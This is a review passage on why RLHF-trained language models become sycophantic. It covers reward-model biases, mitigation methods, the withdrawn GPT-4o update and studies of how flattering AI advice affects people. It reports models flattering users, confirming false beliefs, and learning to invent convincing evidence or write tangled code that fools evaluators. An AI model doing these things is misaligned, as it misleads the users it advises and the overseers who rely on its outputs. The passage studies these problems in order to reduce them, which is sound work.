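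Only the ranking matters when choosing the best of several responses, so even a tiny gap in scores can have a large effect if it is consistent. If every agreeing answer scored just 0.01 above every correction, choosing the best of four would raise agreement from 40% to 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87%. Training with the same gap at $\beta = 5$ would raise it only to 41%. Real scores overlap much more, which weakens the effect.

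### Measuring the gap

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which a user had added a wrong belief. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer but admitted being unsure. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored all the answers.

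The agreeing answers had a higher mean reward than the corrective ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model. It was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better.

The two instructions may have changed more than agreement with the user. An answer written to support the user may be warmer or more assertive, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Some questions also had no factual answer, such as one in which the user asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue.

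The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They applied best-of-$N$ selection to a different model that had no instruction to agree or correct. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the measured gap favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction, as the theory predicts. They used the same reward model to measure the gap and select the responses, so some match was likely. The result is still useful because a gap measured on one model's instructed answers predicted the direction of change in another model's uninstructed answers.

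Across all prompts combined, a version of that second model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version before reinforcement learning. That is a little surprising if most gaps are towards correction. The model's responses may have changed more on prompts with a gap towards agreement, or the reward used in PPO training may have had different gaps, but the comparison can't show which.

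### Mixed results for Claude 2

An earlier test on a commercial system gave less tidy results. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. They measured three forms of sycophancy:

- feedback sycophancy, in which the assistant praises an argument more when the user says they like it;
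- answer sycophancy, in which its accuracy changes with the user's stated belief;
- mimicry, in which it analyses a poem under the wrong poet's name because the user gave that name.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used a reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. Choosing from more responses reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry. But feedback sycophancy and mimicry increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same reward model.

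These results are consistent with the theory, which doesn't predict that RLHF increases sycophancy in general. The reward gap can favour agreement when a prompt asks for comments on an argument, and correction when it asks a factual question. The gap also depends on the responses the starting policy tends to give, and the two experiments started from different policies. A habit rewarded on one kind of prompt can also spread to another. Nobody has published the gaps for these prompts and policies, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

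Checking only whether sycophancy rises or falls is also a lenient test of a reward model. Sharma and colleagues compared the Claude 2 reward model with a copy that scored each conversation after an added exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Responses selected by the original model were consistently more sycophantic than those selected by the copy, even where the original reduced sycophancy overall. Adding the request is a simple correction, but it works only if the reward model can recognise the truthful answer.

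A harder test used the misconceptions from the researchers' other experiment and a policy instructed to be sycophantic. For the most difficult misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model still selected a sycophantic response about 75% of the time when it had 4,096 to choose from. A perfect judge of truthfulness would have done so only about 25% of the time, when no sampled response refuted the claim. So for about half of the most difficult misconceptions, the reward model selected a sycophantic response even though a truthful one was available.

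Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning should have removed it if the reward model had strongly penalised it, but the sycophancy remained after training.

### A bias that grows during training

Bhattacharjee and colleagues show most clearly how a bias grows step by step, although their raters were AI judges. They had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but some rubrics defined the value as agreement. The one for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, a second rubric rewarded the opposite.

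They trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on these rubrics with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The table shows how much more often the copies agreed inappropriately when trained to favour the 20 values than when trained on the opposite rubrics.

| Training steps | Difference in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
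|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

By step 1,000 the difference was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at about 6 points. It was still growing when training stopped. The absolute levels were 39.9% for the rubrics that favoured the values, 36.9% for their opposites and 37.9% for a neutral judge.

The researchers had searched for values likely to cause this problem. Among 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that training can steadily amplify a bias in the grading instructions, but it does not estimate how often ordinary rubrics contain such a bias.

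### How little biased data is enough

A reward model can learn a preference from very few examples. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed every response containing the format they were testing, either bold text or lists, from a preference dataset. They then added a small number of pairs whose responses differed only in that format, always marking the formatted one as better. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 new pairs for each format. An unbiased model would choose the formatted response about half the time.

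| Biased pairs added | Chose bold text | Chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A few hundred pairs were enough to create a strong bias, but the conditions were ideal for learning it because the added labels were unanimous and nothing else in the data contradicted them. A 62% preference spread across ordinary comparisons gives a weaker signal per pair, though it may affect far more pairs. In a sample of Chatbot Arena votes, for example, lists appeared in 39% of the preferred responses and 32% of the others. Some of that difference may be justified, since a list can make instructions easier to follow.

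Training then passed the bias on to the policy. Llama 3 8B already used bold text and lists often, and DPO made it use them more, even with the reward model trained without added pairs. Methods that repeatedly sample from the current policy and score the new responses increased the bias more than a single round of DPO on the same number of scored prompts. Repeated DPO produced about as much bias after its first round, on 20,000 pairs, as ordinary DPO did on 60,000. Zhang and colleagues explain that a policy can change its formatting much more easily than improve its content, so formatting is the quickest way to gain reward.

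The reward model may also exaggerate a preference before policy training begins. The theory of Shapira and colleagues leaves this out because it assumes the reward model fits the votes perfectly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of responses from the data behind four public reward models. When only one response in a pair contained jargon, it was the preferred one 54.4% of the time. They then rewrote responses to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, changing as little else as possible, and collected new human votes. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

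For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human voters on more than half of the pairs. The voters had not labelled the training data, so differences between them and the labellers may explain part of the gap. The reward models did better than the voters on flattery, favouring flattering responses slightly less often.

### Biases in strong reward models

Newer reward models have some of the same faults. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the top scorer on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark of how well reward models rank responses. They kept only questions where the model scored the correct answer highest, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. A perfect reward model would follow every correct suggestion and no wrong ones.

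| Reward model | Followed a wrong suggestion | Followed a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

The top-ranked model, Skywork-Llama-8B, followed wrong suggestions about 30% of the time on questions it could otherwise get right. DeBERTa abandoned the correct answer 40% of the time even when the user had suggested that answer, so deference does not explain every change. The added sentence seems to have confused the model as well.

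All five models also scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged ones, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. Reward models therefore show a bias toward a confident tone similar to the one Hosking and colleagues found in crowdworkers, whatever its source.

Length bias has partly reversed. DeBERTa favoured long answers. The developers of several newer models selected training data to prevent this, but doing so introduced the opposite bias, and those models penalised long correct answers and sometimes chose a shorter wrong one instead.

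A developer can test for these biases only after thinking of them. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose features that might raise the reward, tested each by adding it to responses, and kept refining the most promising. They counted a feature as a bias if the reward model favored it and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, did not. On new prompts, 10 of 17 candidates for Skywork-Llama-8B passed strict statistical tests.

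When users asked about events that had never happened, adding invented details raised the reward by 2.5 on average, equivalent to winning 92% of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. A person who cannot check the facts might also prefer the invented details, but the experiment doesn't show that the preference came from human raters. On many conversational prompts, the reward model also favoured responses with extra spaces between the words. No plausible human expectation would explain that, so some faults in a reward model evidently come from how the network generalises.

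Wang and colleagues caution that a policy may never learn such a bias if it is very unlikely to produce the feature initially. Practical algorithms learn only from the responses they sample, so a policy that never puts three spaces between its words cannot learn that doing so raises its reward. Almost any policy will sometimes agree with a user or invent a detail, however, so it can learn biases toward those behaviors. In the ideal solution, a low initial probability would offer little protection, because at $\beta = 5$ a reward gap of 2.5 multiplies an answer's odds by about 270,000.

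### Penalising agreement

The most direct correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement on a given prompt:

$$\lambda^{*} = \max\Big\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

In the worked example, $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{0.5\beta}$, so the penalty is 0.5 at any $\beta$. Subtracting it closes the gap, and the policy still agrees 40% of the time. Among policies that agree no more often than the starting one, this is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced. The relative probabilities of two agreeing answers, or of two corrections, are the same as under ordinary training.

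The penalty keeps agreement from rising above the original 40% but doesn't reduce it. Calculating it separately for every prompt would also be impractical, so the researchers propose a single penalty for all false beliefs. This can keep average agreement from rising while agreement on individual prompts still changes a great deal. With a penalty of 0.5 and $\beta = 5$, agreement would still rise from 40% to 89% on a prompt with a gap of 1, and fall to 5% on a prompt with no gap.

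A harder problem is that the penalty must apply only when the user is wrong. Suppose a user states a true belief, the starting policy agrees 80% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement and disagreement equally. If the developer mistakes the belief for false and applies the penalty of 0.5, at $\beta = 5$ the policy will agree with the user only 25% of the time. A developer who could reliably tell true beliefs from false ones could also correct the labels.

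The developer also needs a detector for agreement, such as an AI judge. Agreement can be implicit, for example when a response mentions only the evidence that supports the user. A policy trained with the penalty may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward made best-of-N selection less sycophantic. They think lowering sycophancy is relatively easy with a good detector, and that the more important question is whether a developer can do so without losing the other benefits of RLHF.

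*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. This method doesn't require knowing which beliefs are true. Under the paper's assumptions, and with a large enough group of sampled responses, repeating the user's view receives a lower average reward than answering from the model's own information. The paper does not prove that training then reduces sycophancy. The covariance formula can't prove this either, because it assumes a fixed reward, and here each response's reward depends on the other responses in the group.

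### Removing a bias from inside the reward model

Some biases correspond to a single direction in a reward model's internal activity, which a developer can remove without retraining the model. Fein and colleagues averaged the activity for long correct answers, subtracted the average for short ones, and scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction $\mathbf{p}$. Before the model computes a reward from its activity $\mathbf{h}$, they delete the part that lies along $\mathbf{p}$:

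$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The method reduced the biases about length and hedging in all five models, and the bias about an answer's position in a list in three of them. In DeBERTa, the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. When the corrected models chose the best of 64 answers to school mathematics questions, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. With the length correction, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The test for harm allowed a loss of up to five points, as large as the spread among the top five models on the ranking, but the measured loss was much smaller.

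The method did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. This would be expected if the direction represents agreement in general. Unlike the length of a response, sycophancy depends on whether the user is right.

### Retraining with corrected data

Deleting every example that contains a suspect feature is simple but wastes data. When Zhang and colleagues removed all pairs containing bold text or lists, they lost 57% of their data, and the resulting reward model performed worse. They had more success with a reward model that gives separate scores for quality and format. They trained the sum of the two scores to predict the raters' choices and added a penalty for letting the quality score vary with the amount of formatting, so the format score can capture the bias instead.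 This cut the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy. The method needs a reliable count of the unwanted feature, which is easy to get for bold words but not for unwarranted agreement.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added new comparisons. They took pairs in which neither response showed a particular bias, rewrote the rejected response to add it, and kept the original preference. This gave the reward model more training examples in which the jargon-filled or vague response was rejected. On average, it reduced the model's disagreement with the majority of human voters from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length.

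For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The original reward models already favoured flattering responses less often than people did, and the new comparisons widened the difference. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, which is reasonable if the human majority is right. But if people favour flattery because it confirms their beliefs, a reward model that disagrees with them more often may be closer to true utility.

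## Costs to users and developers after release

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it agreed with users too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI's two published accounts of the episode show how much its training, tests and release decision had come to rely on users' immediate approval.

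### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

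An example with invented numbers shows how an extra reward can make a model more likely to agree with users. Suppose the main signal scores an agreeing reply 0.3 below a correction, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score it 0.5 above. If the ratings make up a quarter of the total reward, the agreeing reply scores 0.1 below the correction (0.75 × (−0.3) + 0.25 × 0.5 = −0.1), and training reduces agreement. If they make up half, with the same scores, the agreeing reply comes out 0.1 above, and training increases agreement. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.

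Before release, OpenAI's new model did well in automated evaluations and in an A/B test with a small group of users. Some of the experienced staff who try out each model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off, but some were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which wasn't an explicit part of their testing. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy. It relied on the favourable user results despite the unease of a few experts, and later called this the wrong decision.

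The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which relied on much the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. The expert testers applied a different standard because they knew OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, and these expectations improved their judgement.

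OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight and to let users choose among several default personalities. Offering a choice of personalities may undermine the other measures, because some users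 will choose a flattering one.

Rater expectations probably contributed to the episode. Users were giving thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to replies to their own prompts, usually before they could know how any advice would turn out, so their existing beliefs and hopeful predictions could both have raised the scores of agreeable replies. But people can also enjoy flattery without any particular belief about the answer. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, it blamed several changes and called this an early assessment. Neither account reports a test that removed only the thumbs reward, so it is unknown how much of the problem came from user ratings, and even less certain how much came from expectations.

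### Effects on people who ask for advice

OpenAI's accounts describe what the model did but not how it affected people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured such effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged that the person asking did behave badly, but participants did not see this verdict. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third experiment, participants talked with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns about a real conflict from their own lives.

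The table shows the difference that an endorsing reply made, compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, varied tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varied source (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief of having been in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
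| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. A warm, human tone in the reply made no difference to how far participants thought they were in the right. Being told that a person rather than an AI had written the reply made no difference either, although participants trusted the supposed human more.

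When participants thought the adviser was more objective, an endorsing reply did more to convince them that they were right and reduced their willingness to make amends more. This resembles the assimilation that Darley and Gross found, because the same words had more effect when they seemed to come from a better judge. However, the researchers measured perceived objectivity without manipulating it, so participants may have considered the adviser objective because they liked the verdict.

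The comparison in these experiments exaggerates the effect of flattery alone. In the live chats, according to the paper's 2025 preprint, one version of GPT-4o was told to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, whatever the user had done. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may not have been at fault.

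Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, and found much smaller effects. In their longest study, 1,364 people either had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks or belonged to a group that used no AI. The researchers chose topics on which users might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship. One version of GPT-4o affirmed the user's views, another gave several perspectives without taking sides, and a third challenged the user.

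People normally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic model than with the neutral one (*d* = 0.19, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations). People who used the sycophantic model were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70, *d* = 0.20). The sycophantic model had no significant effect on how much time they spent with others, how well other people seemed to understand them or how open they were to being wrong.

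In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic model didn't make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral model did. Cheng and colleagues measured how far people thought they were in the right, which is a different outcome. Even so, the contrast makes it likely that much of their effect depended on comparing praise with disapproval. There is strong evidence that approving and disapproving advice lead people to judge themselves differently, but weaker evidence on how much more harm an agreeable assistant does than a neutral one.

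### Approval that keeps the incentive alive

The last two rows of the table matter most for training. Participants rated the endorsing replies as better and were more willing to return to the model that gave them. A developer who trained on those ratings, or released whichever model people returned to, would favour the model that left users less willing to repair their relationships. The shoppers who gave good ratings to a chatbot that had misled them created a similar incentive.

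Many users choose a sycophantic model even after trying the alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people hold short conversations with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of a model, then pick the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic version won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected if all three were equally appealing. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. If their answers were sincere, many chose it for something else they valued, not because they mistook agreement for good advice, and better information about the advice might not change their choice.

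Data from a deployed assistant show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) started with 1.5 million conversations with Claude and used an automated classifier to find those with "disempowerment potential", which could leave users with distorted beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. Examples include Claude confirming a user's persecution story and writing every message a user sends in a romance. Severe cases most often involved distorted beliefs, but these occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

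In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs up more often than average. A preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably discourage disempowering responses and sometimes preferred them. Users' high ratings might reflect a real wish to hand decisions over. Conversations with this potential did not necessarily harm users, and most conversations don't show what the user did next.

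Among users who revealed what happened, some immediately regretted sending messages Claude had written. Most who had acted on a false belief that Claude had confirmed still held it. Asking users for a rating later would catch the first kind of harm but often miss the second, because users who are still misled have no reason to lower their score.

Some users object to flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which examined discussions among ChatGPT users, found that many considered it irritating rather than harmful, especially when it delayed the answer. People who discuss the problem online are more likely than most to have noticed it. Open flattery is also easier to spot than a reply that subtly favours the user's position. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants described the sycophantic model as objective or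 fair about as often as they did the critical one. A developer could therefore satisfy the complaints by removing the flattering first sentence, while leaving in place the more harmful tendency to side with the user.

### Raters who accept more wrong answers

Wrong answers can win approval in ways other than agreement. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to spot. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and answering questions had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to check a program written by another small model, and could run it on their own tests.

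The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, a program earned the reward by passing the two easiest tests for the problem, which stood in for a hurried human check. The last column of the table covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

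| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because they used the full three minutes on questions before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

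Evaluators' expectations about what an error looks like help explain why they missed mistakes in the trained models' output. They looked for arguments that contradicted themselves and for code that would crash on unusual inputs. The trained models produced fewer of these signs but still made mistakes. The question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and kept its arguments consistent. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to follow, so evaluators had to rely on a few simple tests, which its faulty programs could pass.

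Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report serious flaws in that study's training. The reward models for the question-answering task never saw the passage, and the model being trained saw only the beginning, which was too short to settle the question in about 86–88% of cases. The model could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised one, so the model could learn little except how to sound convincing.

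Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used the general reward model. They switched to the newer Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the story as before, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two cases or repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, they found that the training setup had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

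*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. The team argues that many companies train on shortened text, and that withholding the passage from the reward model was realistic because raters with limited time can't check long documents. If so, the experiment is about raters who can't see the facts, and it supports the warning by Lang and colleagues that training then rewards whatever looks right. It is much weaker evidence about RLHF in which the rater and the model both have the information they need. The experiment still measured human evaluators' errors, but nobody appears to have repeated that part with a newer model.

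### A loop between output and expectations

Repeated use could also change what raters expect. If people get used to a model's praise, they may start to find neutral replies cold and rate them lower. If developers then train on those ratings, their models would give more praise, which would raise expectations again.

The damage depends on how firmly raters hold to a standard of their own, rather than judging by what they are used to. As a hypothetical example, suppose praise is measured on a scale from 0 to 10 and a level of 2 serves users best. Raters prefer a level halfway between 2 and whatever they are used to, plus 1 because praise is pleasant. Raters who are used to 2 therefore prefer 3. Once a model trained on their ratings has accustomed them to 3, they prefer 3.5, then 3.75, and the level eventually settles at 4, two points above the best level even though the original bias was only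 one point. If raters judged only by what they were used to, the preferred level would rise by 1 each time until it reached the top of the scale.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse a related loop that runs within a single conversation. A user has some initial evidence $d_0$, forms a guess $h^*$ about how something works and tells an assistant. An honest assistant replies with a new example $d_1$ from the real world, and a sycophantic one makes up an example that fits the guess. The user doesn't know this and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule as if the example were real. Averaged over the guesses that users might make and the examples they might receive,

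$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\big] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

Here $p(h \mid d_0)$ is the probability that a user assigns to explanation $h$ before the conversation. The equation means that users as a group learn nothing, because the examples only reflect their own guesses, but each user still grows more confident. Suppose 60 of 100 users guess explanation A and 40 guess explanation B, which is correct. After many made-up examples, 60 are certain of A and 40 are certain of B. With real examples, all 100 would have moved towards B. The users in this model do not want to be proved right, and their only mistake is trusting the examples.

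Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to find a rule behind sets of three numbers. Everyone started with 2, 4, 6, and in each of three rounds they stated a guess and then saw another set from an AI. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people can easily guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. When the AI showed even numbers from a random list, 29.5% found the rule. This fell to 8.4% when the AI had instructions to confirm the user's guess, and to 5.9% with the default GPT-5.1, which had no instructions about which examples to show. The default model also raised people's confidence about as much as the deliberately sycophantic versions.

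More people dropped out of the random-list group than out of the others, but this can't explain the gap. Even if everyone missing from that group had failed, about 25% would have found the rule. It is less clear that sycophancy caused GPT-5.1's responses. A model that simply continues the most obvious pattern would also show 8, 10, 12 after 2, 4, 6, and would leave the user just as confident in the wrong rule. The cause would then be closer to a bias toward typical output than to sycophancy.

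These results concern beliefs, not ratings. A user who becomes surer of a false belief will probably rate a correction lower the next time, but participants in the experiment did not rate the AI later. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closer to testing this. In one of their shorter studies, people who had just talked to the sycophantic model expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (*d* = 0.18). An AI's behaviour can therefore shift a user's expectations, but the expectation measured here was about other people rather than the AI.

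Participants' ratings of the AI gave little sign that they came to expect more from it. They felt slightly more understood by it as the trial went on, whereas the same model should have impressed them less each week if they had quickly got used to affirmation. Measures such as mood and certainty stayed flat or fell a little. Three weeks may be too short for expectations to shift. The trial also never moved people from the sycophantic model to the neutral one, so it could not test whether neutral replies had come to seem cold.

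Field data show a trend that fits the loop but has several other possible causes. *Who's in Charge?* reports that disempowerment potential became more common across more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This was partly because users discussed more personal subjects, but the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects. The timing matches the release of new Claude models, but the trend could also reflect a change in which users gave feedback or growing trust in AI. The data do not follow the same people over time, so they can't show that anyone's standard changed.

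Each link in the loop is plausible, but no study cited here covers the whole loop. A developer could test the most uncertain link by having the same raters judge a fixed set of old comparisons every few months, mixed in with new ones. Because the old responses stay the same, a drift in verdicts towards the more agreeable ones would mean that the raters' standard had changed.

### Sycophancy in deployed models

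The most detailed recent figures on sycophancy in a deployed assistant come from its developer, Anthropic. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a million conversations from March and April 2026 and identified about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An AI judge checked these for signs of sycophancy, such as excessive praise or giving way under pressure, and found it in 9% overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's view and 9% when they did not.

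Anthropic then used the patterns of pushback to write artificial training conversations about relationships. One copy of Claude graded another's replies against the company's written principles, so this part of the training did not depend on users' approval. The researchers tested the resulting models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on subjects the new training data had not covered.

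The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Opus 4.7 differed from Opus 4.6 in many ways, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the new data caused the whole change. The choice of test conversations may also have favored the new model. If some were chosen because Opus 4.6 had failed in them, a different model would tend to do better on that set even if it failed just as often overall. The judge was another Claude model, which may share blind spots with the models it graded.

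Independent tests of earlier models gave much higher numbers. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. On statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as lying about having sent a document, they endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took an explicit side. For a typical model, fewer than a quarter of replies took an explicit side.

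The fall from about 50% to 9% doesn't measure progress, because Cheng and colleagues chose cases in which agreement was likely to be wrong, while Anthropic counted ordinary requests for guidance, in many of which the user had a sensible plan. A fair comparison would put old and new models from several companies through the same cases with the same judge. Anthropic's figures also cover only its own models in spring 2026, before Claude Fable 5.1 and other later releases. They show that a developer can reduce sycophancy by measuring it and training against it, but they don't give a rate for the leading models at the end of the year.

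## Changing how ratings are collected, or who gives them

When Anthropic trained a model on relationship advice, it had another model grade the responses instead of relying on users' approval. Developers can also keep human raters but change what they see, or check their labels afterwards. Each of these changes removes some of the evaluator's expectations but leaves others in place or adds new ones.

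| Change | Expectation it weakens | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the source | Beliefs about who or what wrote the answer | Guesses based on style |
| Use independent raters | The prompt author's belief in their own claim | Beliefs that most people share |
| Supply reference material | Wrong beliefs about facts | Trust in whoever chose the material |
| Audit the labels | Whatever departs from a trusted standard | The auditor's idea of a good answer |
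| Stage a debate | Trust in a single adviser | Firm beliefs, and a weakness for good rhetoric |
| Use an AI judge | The individual rater's beliefs | The judge's own tastes |
| Use a test or rubric | Reactions to each answer | The designer's expectations |

### Hiding the source of an answer

People rate the same text differently depending on who they think wrote it. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated written advice. About half saw it labelled as human and half as AI, whatever its real source. They gave advice labelled as human an average quality rating of 3.91, compared with 3.60 for advice labelled as AI. But they rated AI-written advice higher than human-written advice, by 4.05 to 3.46, so accurate labels would have put the higher-rated advice at a disadvantage.

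The same thing happened in live conversation. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, everyone talked to the same chatbot, but those who thought it was human rated its support at 7.12 on average, and those who knew it was an AI rated it at 6.34. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* found that people saw more empathy in a medical answer if they believed a physician had written it, whether or not one had.

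Authorship labels can also change the result of a comparison. Participants in *The human-authorship halo* (2025) chose which of two passages better matched a literary style. They picked the AI's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% when the experimenters swapped the labels.

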